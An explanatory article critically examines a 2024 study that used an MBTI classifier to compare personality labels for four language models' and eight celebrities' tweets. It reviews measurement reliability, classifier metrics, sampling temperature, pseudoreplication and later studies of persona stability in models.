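# Do language models have a stable persona? Checking personality scores from generated text against the writing of public figures

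## Personality, text classifiers and personas: the basic ideas

A language model is a computer program that continues a given text. ChatGPT, Claude and other chat assistants run on such models, and users readily describe them as cheerful or cautious, as they would a person. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to measure these impressions with the tools of personality psychology. Some give the model a self-report questionnaire, in which it rates statements about itself. Others use external evaluation, in which a separate program or a human rater scores the writer's personality based on text the model produced. Both groups want to know whether a model has a stable persona. A persona is the character a model presents in its text, and it is stable if it persists across samples, tasks and situations.

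In *Identifying Multiple Personalities in Large Language Models with External Evaluation*, Song, Adachi and colleagues (2024) applied external evaluation to four models and, as a check, to eight celebrities' tweets. They assigned each model and celebrity one of 16 personality types. The value of such a label depends first on where the types come from.

### Traits and types

Personality is a person's characteristic ways of thinking, feeling and behaving, which psychologists mostly describe in terms of traits. According to Noba's teaching text *Personality Traits*, a trait must be somewhat consistent across situations and somewhat stable over time, and it must vary between people. For example, talkativeness is a trait because someone talkative at home tends to be talkative at work, and some people talk far more than others. Walking on two feet is not a trait because nearly everyone does it.

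The most widely used set of traits is the Big Five:

- openness, a taste for new ideas, art and ways of living
- conscientiousness, which covers care, punctuality and hard work
- extraversion, or being sociable and talkative
- agreeableness, a readiness to go along with others
- neuroticism, the tendency to feel worry, anger or sadness often

Each trait is measured on a continuous scale. Most people score near the middle, and a person's score on one trait is a weak predictor of their scores on the other four.

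The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) instead sorts people into 16 types. Katharine Briggs and her daughter Isabel Briggs Myers developed it during the Second World War from ideas of the psychiatrist Carl Jung. Its four pairs of opposites roughly concern where people direct their attention (extraversion or introversion, E/I), how they take in information (sensing or intuition, S/N), how they decide (thinking or feeling, T/F), and how they deal with the outer world (judging or perceiving, J/P). One letter from each pair gives a type such as INFJ. In *MBTI Form M Manual Supplement*, from the test's publisher, Schaubhut, Herk and Thompson (2009) hold that every person inherently belongs to one of the 16 types.

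The MBTI questionnaire gives a continuous score on each of four scales, and each letter of the type comes from cutting a scale in two. Suppose the extraversion scale runs from 0 to 100 with the cut at 50. Anna scores 51, Ben 49 and Carl 5. Anna gets an E, while Ben and Carl both get an I, although Ben's score is much closer to Anna's. If Ben scores 52 next month, he changes type. Many people are in Ben's position, because most score near the middle of such scales. If each letter had an 85 percent chance of staying the same on a retest, independently of the others, the whole type would stay the same only about 52 percent of the time. Most personality researchers prefer the Big Five partly because of this problem, and many of them reject the idea that people come in types at all.

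The MBTI is still attractive for practical reasons. Song and colleagues chose it because they found the five scores of a Big Five result hard to analyse and compare, whereas a researcher can count how often each four-letter MBTI label comes up.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when you repeat it. For example, a bathroom scale is reliable if it shows 80 kilos each time you step on it three times in a morning. Validity is the extent to which a measurement captures what you say it measures. Using your weight as a measure of fitness is a problem of validity, because a heavy person may be athletic or inactive, and repeated weighing can't show which.

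For the MBTI, Schaubhut and colleagues tested reliability by having 409 people take the questionnaire twice, at intervals from under three weeks to several years. The correlations between first and second scores ranged from .57 to .81, depending on the scale and the interval (1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same standing). These correlations are respectable, but they are for the continuous scores. A letter can change even when the score has hardly moved, and the Myers & Briggs Foundation itself says that critics of the test's consistency over time object to this either-or scoring.

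### Why some researchers stopped asking the model

The obvious way to test a language model's personality is to give it a personality questionnaire. Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, did so with about 1,000 statements covering the Big Five traits. The model rated each statement by picking one of five options, lettered A to E, from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". Some statements count towards a trait and others against it, so "very accurate" earns 5 points for openness on "love to daydream" but 1 point on "dislike changes". The trait score is the average of these points. The five models in the main results had between 1.5 and 30 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. All were base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants.

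The researchers then listed the same options in reverse order. Earlier studies had found that this doesn't affect people's answers, but it changed the models' answers considerably. The neuroticism score of OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, fell from 3.55 to 2.38, from above the human average of 2.80 to below it.

With the letters removed, the order of the options had almost no effect, but four of the five models answered "very accurate" to every statement, and the fifth answered "very inaccurate" to nearly all of them. Their average scores were still close to people's. Agreeing with every statement gives an openness score of 3.38, compared with 3.44 for people, because the statements that count against the trait cancel most of those that count towards it. When the researchers left the statement blank, the models favoured the same answer as before. Correcting for this built-in bias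 made the answers more varied, but the order of the options then affected them again.

So answers can be perfectly repeatable and still carry no information about the one who gives them. It is unclear how far this finding extends, because the models were small by present standards and lacked the training that makes an assistant follow instructions. A review of later questionnaire studies, *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), found mixed results. Song and colleagues (2023) concluded that a better test would give the model a situation and score its reaction, because answering a questionnaire takes introspection, which a language model may not be capable of, while reacting to a text is what it does all the time. This approach is called external evaluation, and it requires a way to score the reaction.

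### How a classifier learns to predict personality

A text classifier is a program that assigns text one of a fixed set of labels, as a spam filter does. To build one for personality, researchers need text from many people whose type they already know, which they usually get from an online forum where members state their MBTI type. Song and colleagues used a public dataset of 8,675 entries from PersonalityCafe, each pairing one member's type with excerpts from that member's last 50 posts.

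The researchers trained four copies of the language model Llama2-7B, which already handles English well, one for each pair of letters. The E/I copy takes a member's 50 posts as input and outputs a probability that the writer is an introvert. The training program compares this with the member's stated letter and adjusts the copy's parameters slightly to make that letter more probable. It repeats this for other members, going through the whole training set five times. The researchers trained on 81 percent of the entries, used 9 percent to check progress and held back the last 10 percent for the final test, because a classifier can do well on its training examples just by memorising them.

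This procedure gives the classifier no definition of introversion, so it learns whatever in the posts goes together with the letter I. That may be a reserved manner, but it may equally be a favourite subject, a slang term or the word "introvert".

A classifier's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right, can be very misleading when one answer is rare. In a group of 50 sensing types and 950 intuitive types, a classifier that answers "intuitive" for everybody is 95 percent accurate but never finds a sensing type. Another classifier might answer "sensing" for 60 people and be right about 30 of them. It misses 20 sensing types and mislabels 30 intuitive ones, for a total of 50 mistakes. Its accuracy is also 95 percent, even though it has clearly learned something about the difference between the types.

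The F1 score separates the two. It combines precision, the share of "sensing" answers that are right (30 of 60, or 0.5), with recall, the share of sensing types that the classifier finds (30 of 50, or 0.6):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / 1.1 ≈ 0.55

The classifier that always answers "intuitive" has a recall of zero for sensing types and, by convention, an F1 of zero. Real classifiers can also have a much lower F1 than accuracy. In Song and colleagues' comparison, an earlier MBTI classifier called D-DGCN had an average accuracy of 78.2 percent per letter pair but an F1 of only 53.5 percent.

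Errors also compound across the four letters. A classifier that gets each letter right 70 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets all four right only 24 percent of the time. The earlier systems in the same comparison came close to this, with around 70 percent accuracy per letter and around 30 percent for the full type.

### How a language model produces text

To produce the text to be scored, a person gives the model a prompt, which is an instruction or the opening of a text. Song and colleagues, for instance, asked each model to write a tweet about a news event. The model then generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce a different text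 each time.

Two settings, temperature and top-p, control how random the choice of each word is. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the candidates after "The match was" are "great" at 50 percent, "close" at 30, "dull" at 15 and "biblical" at 5, a temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.2 raises "great" to about 93 percent and lowers "close" to about 7, with almost nothing left for the others. Top-p then removes the least probable candidates. With a top-p of 0.95, the software keeps the most probable candidates until their total reaches at least 95 percent, which here leaves "great" and "close".

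Song and colleagues used those values, which are conservative, for all four models. At such settings, a model's answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so most of the variety in a collection of its texts probably comes from differences between the prompts.

### One model, many characters

A person writes in more or less one voice, but a language model learns from the writing of an enormous number of people. To predict how a text continues, it has to take account of who is writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. A good continuation depends on what each of them knows and wants. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author who can write many characters, which they call personas. On their account, further training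 with sample dialogues refines one persona, the helpful Assistant, the one users normally meet. They are unsure how complete this account is.

The default persona can shift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a conversation between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in emotional distress, in which the model's internal activity gradually drifted away from the pattern typical of the Assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a more lasting change, in which the Assistant took on some traits of human characters after extra training on stories about them.

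With so many voices available, "the model has a stable persona" can mean at least three things:

- The model's labels repeat. A classifier that scores fresh text, written under the same conditions, gives the same type again.
- Its character persists across situations. The same traits appear when the task changes, or the person it is talking to.
- It has a character at all. Something in the model gives rise to the traits, sets it apart from other models and affects what it does.

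Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the others. A program that pasted the same cheerful weather report into every reply would always get the same label, but nobody would say it had a personality. A writer who does have a personality may still get different labels, either because they score close to the cutoff between two letters, as Ben does, or because the classifier is poor.

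Zierahn and colleagues use a demanding definition of personality with six criteria: traits are internal, last over time, hold across situations, differ between individuals, influence behaviour and summarise it fairly. They review research on Big Five tests of language models and conclude that the models fully meet none of the six. For several criteria, including stability over time and influence on behaviour, the studies are inconclusive or conflict, so they don't establish that the models fail.

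People's behavior also varies across situations. The psychologist Walter Mischel pointed out in 1968 that a child who cheats on a school test may follow every rule in a game. Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026), in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, cite findings that only 18 to 33 percent of the variation in people's momentary Big Five states is between people. The rest is within each person, from one moment to the next. A model whose scores vary may therefore not be unusual, and finding out whether they vary more than people's scores requires scoring human writing in the same way.

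## The study that scored four models and eight celebrities the same way

In February 2024, Song and colleagues published a comparison of four language models and eight celebrities, to find out whether a writer keeps the same personality type when the writing task changes. The models were ChatGPT and the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, all now several generations old. Each model wrote Twitter posts about news events and comments on other people's tweets, and a classifier assigned personality types to both. The researchers then ran the same classifier on the celebrities' posts and comments.

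Wen, Yang and colleagues found in a June 2024 review, *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition*, that most researchers still gave models questionnaires. They also listed a few earlier studies of free text. In one, a classifier scored a model's written answers to questionnaire items, and in another, human raters read short essays models had written about realistic scenarios. Song and colleagues thought earlier researchers had not validated their tests, so they added the celebrities to validate theirs.

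### How fifty tweets become one type

The classifier consists of the four fine-tuned copies of Llama2-7B, one for each pair of letters. Song and colleagues trained them on the dataset of 8,675 forum members using LoRA, a method that adds a small number of parameters and trains only those. The classifier got the full type right for 81 percent of the forum members it had not seen, far more than the earlier systems did, although tweets may be harder for it than forum posts. A single copy that chose among all 16 types did about equally well, but the researchers kept the four-part version because it was the more common design and made their results easier to compare.

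The classifier learned from 50 posts at a time, so it also needs 50 texts to produce a label. Each label therefore describes a batch of tweets rather than a single tweet.

For the posts, Song and colleagues took several thousand news articles from November 2023 and summarised them into events. The system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message, was "Generate a Twitter post". The user's message was "As a user on Twitter, write a tweet on the following contents", followed by an event summary.

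For the comments, they collected 5,000 tweets from the same month, split almost evenly among ten topics: Bitcoin, the NFL, music, the Oscars, travel, fashion, food, fitness, gaming and technology. The system prompt was now "Generate a Twitter comment", and the user's message was "As a user on Twitter, write a tweet to comment on this Tweet", followed by the tweet.

The study used recent material so that the models could not repeat tweets from their training data. It also kept the prompts plain, because a more elaborate prompt might itself suggest a character. But both prompts instruct the model to write as a Twitter user, so the labels describe the character a model adopts for that task, which may differ from the Assistant people meet in an ordinary chat.

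Each model wrote 4,500 posts and 5,000 comments at the conservative settings already described (temperature 0.2, top-p 0.95), with a maximum length of 200, presumably in tokens. The scoring then went as follows, taking the posts of the 7B model as an example:

1. Software draws 50 posts at random from the model's 4,500. Each post returns to the pool after its turn, so it can come up again.
2. The 50 posts go to the four copies of the classifier. Each copy picks the more probable letter of its pair, for example E, S, T and J.
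3. The four letters make one type, here ESTJ.
4. The software repeats this until it has 100 types. The most frequent one becomes the model's type for posts.

Applying the same steps to the 5,000 comments gives the model's type for comments. Four models and eight celebrities, with two kinds of text each, make 24 collections. Each collection has 100 labels, for a total of 2,400. The 100 labels all come from the same pool of texts, which limits how much we can conclude from their agreement.

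### The models' labels

The most frequent types were these:

| Model | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B | ESTJ | INFJ |
| Llama 2, 13B | ESTJ | INFP |
| Llama 2, 7B | ESTJ | INFP |
| ChatGPT | INFJ | INFJ |

The labels for the Llama 2 7B and 13B models changed between ESTJ and INFP, which differ in all four letters. The 70B model's label changed in three. A person like Ben, whose extraversion score is right beside the cutoff, would alternate between two types that differ in one letter, so being close to a single cutoff can't explain the Llama 2 results.

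ChatGPT changed much less. Its top label was INFJ for both posts and comments, but INFJ and INFP were nearly tied in posts, while INFJ was far ahead of every other type in comments. This difference doesn't appear in the table, which shows only the most common type. The entry would be INFJ whether 95 of 100 sets came out as INFJ or only 49 did and 47 came out as INFP.

Song and colleagues describe ChatGPT's two distributions as extremely different and infer that it behaves very differently in the two tasks. That seems too strong. INFJ and INFP differ only in the last letter, and the classifier made the most mistakes on J/P, getting 90 percent of those letters right, compared with 96 percent for sensing or intuition. ChatGPT's posts would produce a near tie if they scored close to the cut between J and P, and a modest change in score could then turn the tie into a clear majority. The published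 results contain only the labels, not the classifier's probabilities, so we can't tell how far the scores moved.

The evidence for large shifts thus comes from the three Llama 2 models. These are different sizes of one developer's model and share much of their training, so they are closer to one example than to three. Song and colleagues call the types for posts and comments significantly different, but they report no statistical test. A test would have been useful for ChatGPT, though its absence matters little for the Llama 2 models because the change is so large.

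### The celebrity check

A classifier might label replies differently from other tweets, whoever wrote them. Replies address someone, for instance, and often make little sense without the tweet they respond to. If such differences were enough to change the label, the shifts would be an artefact of the classifier rather than evidence about the models.

Song and colleagues downloaded posts and comments by eight celebrities from different fields. They withheld the names, citing proprietary reasons, and don't state how many tweets they collected per person. For each celebrity, they drew 100 sets of 50 posts and 100 sets of 50 comments and scored them as before. The table gives the most frequent and second most frequent type in each case.

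| Celebrity | Posts, first | Posts, second | Comments, first | Comments, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | INTJ | INFJ | INTJ | INFJ |
| II | INFJ | ENFJ | INFJ | ENFJ |
| III | INFJ | ENFJ | INFJ | ENFJ |
| IV | INFJ | ENFJ | INFJ | ENFJ |
| V | INFJ | INFP | INFJ | INFP |
| VI | INFJ | INTJ | ENTJ | ENFJ |
| VII | INFJ | INFP | INFJ | INFP |
| VIII | INFJ | ISFJ | INFJ | ENFJ |

The top label was the same in posts and comments for seven of the eight celebrities, and the second label also matched for six of those seven. Celebrity VI's top label changed from INFJ in posts to ENTJ in comments. Song and colleagues also found that the full distributions were very similar for nearly all the celebrities.

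No celebrity's true type was known, so the check can't show that any label is correct. If Celebrity II is really an ESTP, the classifier made the same mistake twice. Like moving a bathroom scale to another room, the check shows only whether the reading stays the same.

The two tables show that the models and the celebrities got similar types for their comments. All four models came out as INFJ or INFP, and six of the eight celebrities came out as INFJ. For posts, ChatGPT and all the celebrities still got types that begin with IN, but the Llama 2 models got ESTJ. The main difference is therefore in how Llama 2 wrote posts about the news. This may be because the prompt supplied a summary of an event, and a tweet that restates such a summary is likely to sound factual and impersonal.

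### The argument and its weak points

Song and colleagues draw a broad conclusion from these results. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Personality is an enduring characteristic, so a writer who has one should get about the same distribution of types for posts as for comments.
2. The models' distributions for posts and comments differ.
3. The difference comes either from the classifier or from the models.
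4. The classifier gives nearly all the celebrities similar distributions for posts and comments.
5. The difference therefore does not come from the classifier.
6. So language models exhibit different personalities in different roles, and people do not.

They add that the definition of personality used for people may not apply to language models at all.

The definition does little to support the argument here. Song and colleagues support the claim that people are consistent partly by citing Green's *Personality Consistency and Situational Influences on Behavior* (2018). But Green found that people differ in how consistently they express their personality across situations, and that this affects their behaviour at work. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), Nagao, Terao and colleagues draw on Mischel and other psychologists who expect behaviour to vary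 with the situation. Shifting scores alone therefore don't distinguish a model from a person.

The argument depends on comparing the models with the celebrities. Seven of the eight celebrities kept their top label when they moved from posts to comments, but the Llama 2 models did not. This counts against the explanation that the classifier changes its label for every writer who makes that move. The one celebrity whose label changed moved towards E and T, whereas the Llama 2 models moved towards I and F, so there is no sign that comments push all writers in one direction.

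However, the check could easily have missed such a push. The Llama 2 labels moved towards I, N and F, and the labels for seven of the eight celebrities' posts already contained all three letters. Their top labels therefore had almost no room to change, even if comments did push every writer that way. A better test would have included people whose posts the classifier labelled ESTJ.

Song and colleagues go further and claim that the check rules out the classifier as a cause of the models' inconsistency. But a classifier can be steady on human tweets and still react to something that only the models' tweets contain. Suppose it has learned to treat expressions of sympathy as a sign of F. A model that opens most of its replies with a kind word, but writes about the news without one, will get an F in comments and a T in posts. A celebrity who rarely offers sympathy in either will keep the same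 letter. The change in the model's wording would be real, but it would not by itself show a change of personality.

The argument also assumes that the cause must be either the classifier or the model, but it could be the writing task. The researchers chose what the models wrote about, while the celebrities chose their own subjects, so the task may have changed more between posts and comments for the models than for the celebrities. The claim that people do not shift rests on eight public figures, most of whom got the same label.

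Song and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier's mistakes leave some uncertainty, even though they scored 100 sets of tweets instead of one. Repetition evens out the luck of which tweets end up in a set, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the classifier makes every time. The researchers also acknowledge that they offer no new definition of personality for language models and no new way to measure it.

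The point about mistakes is hard to reconcile with their claim that the celebrity check rules out the classifier's effects. They also conclude that accurate tools for measuring a language model's personality don't yet exist. If so, their own classifier isn't accurate either, and its labels can't support the claim that "the models have different personalities in different roles." A safer conclusion is that Llama 2's writing changed a great deal between the two tasks on a measure that changed little for most of the celebrities.

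### Later studies of newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of posts and comments with newer models. An exact repeat is impossible because Song and colleagues withheld the celebrities' names and did not specify which version of ChatGPT they used. But a new team could choose its own public figures and copy the rest of the procedure, which is simple. Several later studies share parts of the design.

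The closest study is by Sotto Porat and Rabinovich (2025), who scored human and machine text with one classifier in *Who are you, ChatGPT?*. They collected open-ended questions from Reddit, along with more than 30,000 replies by users, and had six models answer a selection of the questions. The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5-72B. They compared the models' answers with 11,678 of the human replies. The classifier was trained on Reddit discussions and gave each reply five scores between 0 and 1, one for each Big Five trait. A score of 0.85 for extraversion, for example, means that the classifier rates a high level of extraversion as very likely.

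All six models scored higher than people on agreeableness. The human average was 0.309, and the models' averages ranged from 0.330 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.419 for Llama 3.3. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich also report that the models were less neurotic than people, but this holds for only five of the six, since Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.518, slightly above the human 0.512. Extraversion was about the same for models and people. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 barely changed the averages, which suggests that the low temperature in the 2024 study probably did not determine its results either.

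These results can't show whether a model's persona is stable. The models wrote only replies, so their scores couldn't be compared across tasks. The human replies came from thousands of anonymous users, and Sotto Porat and Rabinovich compared group averages without following any one person. They also told each model to "behave like several social media users" and to make its replies diverse, which is close to asking it not to have a single persona.

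Other studies have tested stability more directly. *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested people and models repeatedly and found that the models' scores fluctuated more than the people's. This agrees with the 2024 conclusion, but the scores came from questionnaires, not free text. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) gave models a persona, such as a happy high school teacher, and had them complete surveys and write essays and social media posts. The models kept to their personas more consistently when the task was more structured and when they had more context.

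Nagao and colleagues provide the best evidence that a newer model's scores also shift with its role. They had GPT-5.2 hold ten-turn conversations with another AI agent, in which GPT-5.2 played a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer there. In some conversations they also told it to have a certain trait or to write in an emotional or a rational style. They ran 20 conversations for each of 54 combinations, for a total of 1,080 in English and another 1,080 in Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated GPT-5.2's side of each conversation from 1 to 5 on the Big Five traits.

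Even when GPT-5.2 had no instructions about its personality or style, its scores depended on its role. In the English conversations, it seemed more conscientious as a salesperson or customer than as a chat partner, and more open as a chat partner. These differences were fairly small, but they grew when the prompt asked for openness, conscientiousness or neuroticism. In an analysis of 120 conversations, role accounted for about 42 percent of the variation in openness scores, and the personality instruction for about 25 percent.

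Some of this is unsurprising, since a person buying a television has less reason to speculate about art than someone making small talk. To check their ratings, Nagao and colleagues had a second model, o3-mini, rate the English conversations. Correlations between the two sets of ratings ranged from .50 for agreeableness to .90 for neuroticism, so the pattern doesn't depend entirely on which model does the rating. But Nagao and colleagues did not score any human conversations, and people playing the same three roles might have shifted just as much.

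## What a hundred repeated labels can show

If 72 of the 100 labels that Song and colleagues assigned to a writer's posts are INFJ, that figure shows how far the average text in that one collection lies from the cutoffs between letters. It also depends on how many texts the researchers chose to put in each set, so it doesn't mean that the writer has a 72 percent chance of being an INFJ.

### Drawing again from the same pool

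Each set of 50 tweets is drawn from the same pool of existing texts, so a hundred labels cover no more behaviour than the pool itself. Similarly, someone who draws 50 marbles from a jar, notes their colours, puts them back and repeats this 100 times will learn the mix of colours in that jar quite exactly, but nothing about the next jar from the same factory.

Two sets of 50 drawn from a model's 4,500 posts share about 0.6 posts on average (50 × 50 / 4,500). Two sets of 50 from a pool of 200 tweets would share 12.5, or about 10 different tweets if a set can include the same tweet twice. The size of the celebrities' pools is unknown, so their labels may be based on much less writing than the models' labels.

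### How a slight lean becomes a firm label

Suppose a classifier scores every post from introverted to extraverted and labels a set of posts I or E by its average score. One writer's average lies 0.2 standard deviations on the I side of the cutoff. (The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a single score and the average.) If the scores follow a bell curve, 58 percent of single posts fall on the I side, which is little better than chance.

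Averaging 50 independent post scores cancels out most of their random variation, making the standard deviation smaller than that of a single score by a factor of √50, or about 7.1. The lean stays the same, so it equals 0.2 × 7.1 ≈ 1.4 standard deviations of the set average, and 92 percent of sets are labeled I. If the other three scales have equal leans and vary independently, all four letters match their leans in 0.92⁴, or about 72 percent, of sets.

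| Lean on each scale | Single posts on that side | Sets of 50 on that side | Sets with the same full type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52% | 64% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 92% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 66% | 99.8% | 99% |

With a lean of 0.4, about a third of single posts still fall on the wrong side of each scale, yet 99 of 100 labels agree. Larger sets also raise agreement, without any change in the writer. If the researchers had used sets of 200 posts, a lean of 0.2 would have been enough to produce 99 percent agreement.

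This calculation is simplified. The real classifier processes 50 posts together instead of averaging 50 separate scores, and one striking post may count for more than the others. Posts about the same subject also tend to be alike. The percentages would therefore differ, but any classifier that combines evidence from many texts will to some extent turn slight leans into firm labels.

The same arithmetic shows why the size of the pool matters. Suppose a celebrity has no long-run lean between E and I. Any 200 of their tweets will still lean slightly to one side by chance, and in about one such pool in 20, the lean is large enough for at least 84 percent of sets to get the same letter. For a pool of 4,500, that figure is only 58 percent. A match between posts and comments gives some protection against mistaking a chance lean for a real one, because chance would have to push both pools in the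 same direction.

### Writers, situations and samples

A hundred labels for one writer's posts reflect only how much the writer's texts vary within the same task. The writer's average may also shift when the task changes. To judge whether a persona is stable, researchers need to compare the size of these shifts with the differences between writers. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison with questionnaires in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*. Answers varied less across five repeats with the same model than between different models, but they shifted when the language changed between Chinese and English.

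AI benchmarks raise a similar problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the uncertainty in a test score into a part that comes from the randomness of a model's answers and a part that comes from the choice of questions. Asking the same questions again reduces only the first part. In one of Miller's examples, repetition can remove at most two thirds of the variance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, adds that repeated runs on fixed questions can't measure how much the choice of questions matters. Redrawing tweets from a pool tells us even less, because the model doesn't produce any new answers.

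In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate stable differences between people from the influence of the situation on their writing. They collected three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users who were active in at least three forums. Software extracted features from each post, and GPT-4o used these to answer questionnaires as if it were the post's author. Differences between users made up 26 to 28 percent of the variance in the scores. The other 72 to 74 percent was between posts by the same user, which Harry and colleagues attribute to the situation.

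That interpretation is doubtful. With so few posts per person, it is hard to separate the influence of the situation from ordinary variation between posts and from scoring errors, and *Personas Are Not People* (2026) notes that the figure still includes measurement noise. There was probably a lot of noise, because two ways of extracting the features produced scores for the same characteristic that correlated at only .06 on average. Harry and colleagues attribute this to a difference in calibration, but a difference in scale alone doesn't lower a correlation. They also argue that noise would not have produced such similar results for all 26 characteristics, but it could have if all the scores were about equally noisy.

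Generalizability theory, a branch of the statistics of testing, combines these sources of variation in a single coefficient between 0 and 1. The coefficient estimates how well the scores would tell the same writers apart if researchers measured them again with new situations and new texts:

G = var_p / (var_p + var_pc/k + var_e/(kn))

Here var_p is the variance between the writers' long-run averages, var_pc is the variance that arises because writers change differently from one situation to another, and var_e is the variance between texts by one writer in one situation. The researchers sample k situations and n texts in each.

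If the three variances are 1, 1 and 10, the formula gives these results:

| Situations | Texts in each | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 500 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.81 |

Collecting ten times as many texts in one situation barely raises the coefficient, and even a million could not raise it above 0.50. Spreading the original 50 texts over five situations raises it much more. The formula doesn't include the number of times the software redraws a set from the pool.

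*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses a related formula to choose between more repeats and more models when planning tests of chatbots' brand recommendations. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which differences between four models made up only 0.8 percent of the variance in a score. The coefficient was 0.018 for a test with one prompt format and one sample of items. Averaging over more prompt formats, but not more items, made the score more reliable.

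In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) also found that situations mattered more than random variation. They had models choose between pairs of countries, for example by which has the more interesting culture, either with no further context or while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context made a significant difference in 37 percent of comparisons, compared with 10 percent for rewording the prompt and 5 percent for changing the temperature.

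Trhlik and colleagues also ran an exploratory test closer to external evaluation. Nine models each wrote 2,500 texts on 100 topics in the same five contexts, and the researchers scored these for the Big Five and six emotions. The models did not keep the same order in every context on any trait. Agreement between rankings averaged 0.66, where 1 means identical rankings. However, the models' scores were close enough that small shifts could reorder them, so the changes in ranking don't imply dramatic changes in the writing.

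### Counting writers instead of labels

Song and colleagues draw a conclusion about language models and people in general, but the evidence for it is 12 writers, however many labels each has. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains the same point with a simulated computer network, where a million data packets from one run are one experimental unit observed a million times. Counting such observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), researchers make this mistake when they treat repeated answers from one model like answers from different people, which makes their results look more certain than they are.

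Suppose a writer's top type makes up 55 percent of the labels for posts and 60 percent of those for comments. With 100 labels for each, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.47, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 47 percent of the time. If the same text were relabeled to give 10,000 labels for each, and the percentages did not change, the p-value would be below one in a billion.

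A better test uses each writer once. The top label for posts matched the top label for comments for 7 of the 8 celebrities and 1 of the 4 models. Given 8 matches among 12 writers, Fisher's exact test calculates the probability that chance would distribute them at least this unevenly. There are 495 ways to choose which 8 writers match. Exactly one model matches in 32 of them, and no model matches in one. The p-value is therefore 33/495, or 0.067, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A test with 12 writers can detect only very large differences, so this result doesn't show that models and people are equally consistent.

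Even the p-value of 0.067 is too favourable to the claim, because the test assumes that the writers are independent, but three of the four models are versions of Llama 2. If those three count as one writer, the test compares 7 of 8 celebrities with 1 of 2 models, and the p-value rises to 0.38.

Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends treating results from fewer than five models as descriptions of those models only. Even five may be too few. A generalizability analysis of five models in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) gave a coefficient of 0.25, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, which covers most of the possible values.

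The evidence is much stronger for a narrower claim, such as that Llama 2 7B wrote differently in these two tasks. The right unit for that claim is the single text, and there are thousands of texts. But they are not fully independent, because the comments reply to tweets on only ten topics, and two replies about Bitcoin are probably similar. If scores for comments on the same topic had a correlation of .05, the 5,000 comments would provide as much information about topics in general as about 190 independent comments (5,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.05)). Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the average score, on DROP, a reading test with several questions on each passage.

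### What a low temperature does

The models' low temperature of 0.2 can make the labels more consistent even if the average text stays the same. In the averaging example, the lean is measured in standard deviations of single posts. If a lower temperature halves that standard deviation, a lean of 0.2 becomes 0.4, and the share of sets with the same type rises from 72 to 99 percent.

The effect on Song and colleagues' results was probably smaller, because much of the variety in the texts came from the prompts. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), randomness within a model accounted for about 11 to 34 percent of the variance. Removing a third of the variance would raise the 72 percent in the example to about 84 percent.

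Low temperature can't explain why the Llama 2 labels changed between posts and comments, but it may have exaggerated the change. Suppose a model's average is 0.1 standard deviations on the T side of the cutoff in posts and equally far on the F side in comments. About 76 percent of sets then get a T in posts, and 76 percent get an F in comments. If a lower temperature halves the standard deviation, both figures rise to 92 percent, although neither average has moved. The celebrities' tweets have no temperature setting, so their labels may look more mixed than the models' for this reason alone.

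*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) reports a similar distortion in simulated experiments. At temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, some effects were more than 4 times as large as the spread of the answers, and one was 21.6 times as large. In a large project that repeated such experiments with people, no effect was more than twice as large as the spread.

This kind of consistency also doesn't indicate accuracy. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade the same essays several times at a temperature of 0.7, and repeated some of the grading at 0. Depending on the model, 38 to 100 percent of the variation between repeats came from the temperature. Each model was quite consistent with itself, but the harshest and the most lenient differed by an average of 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

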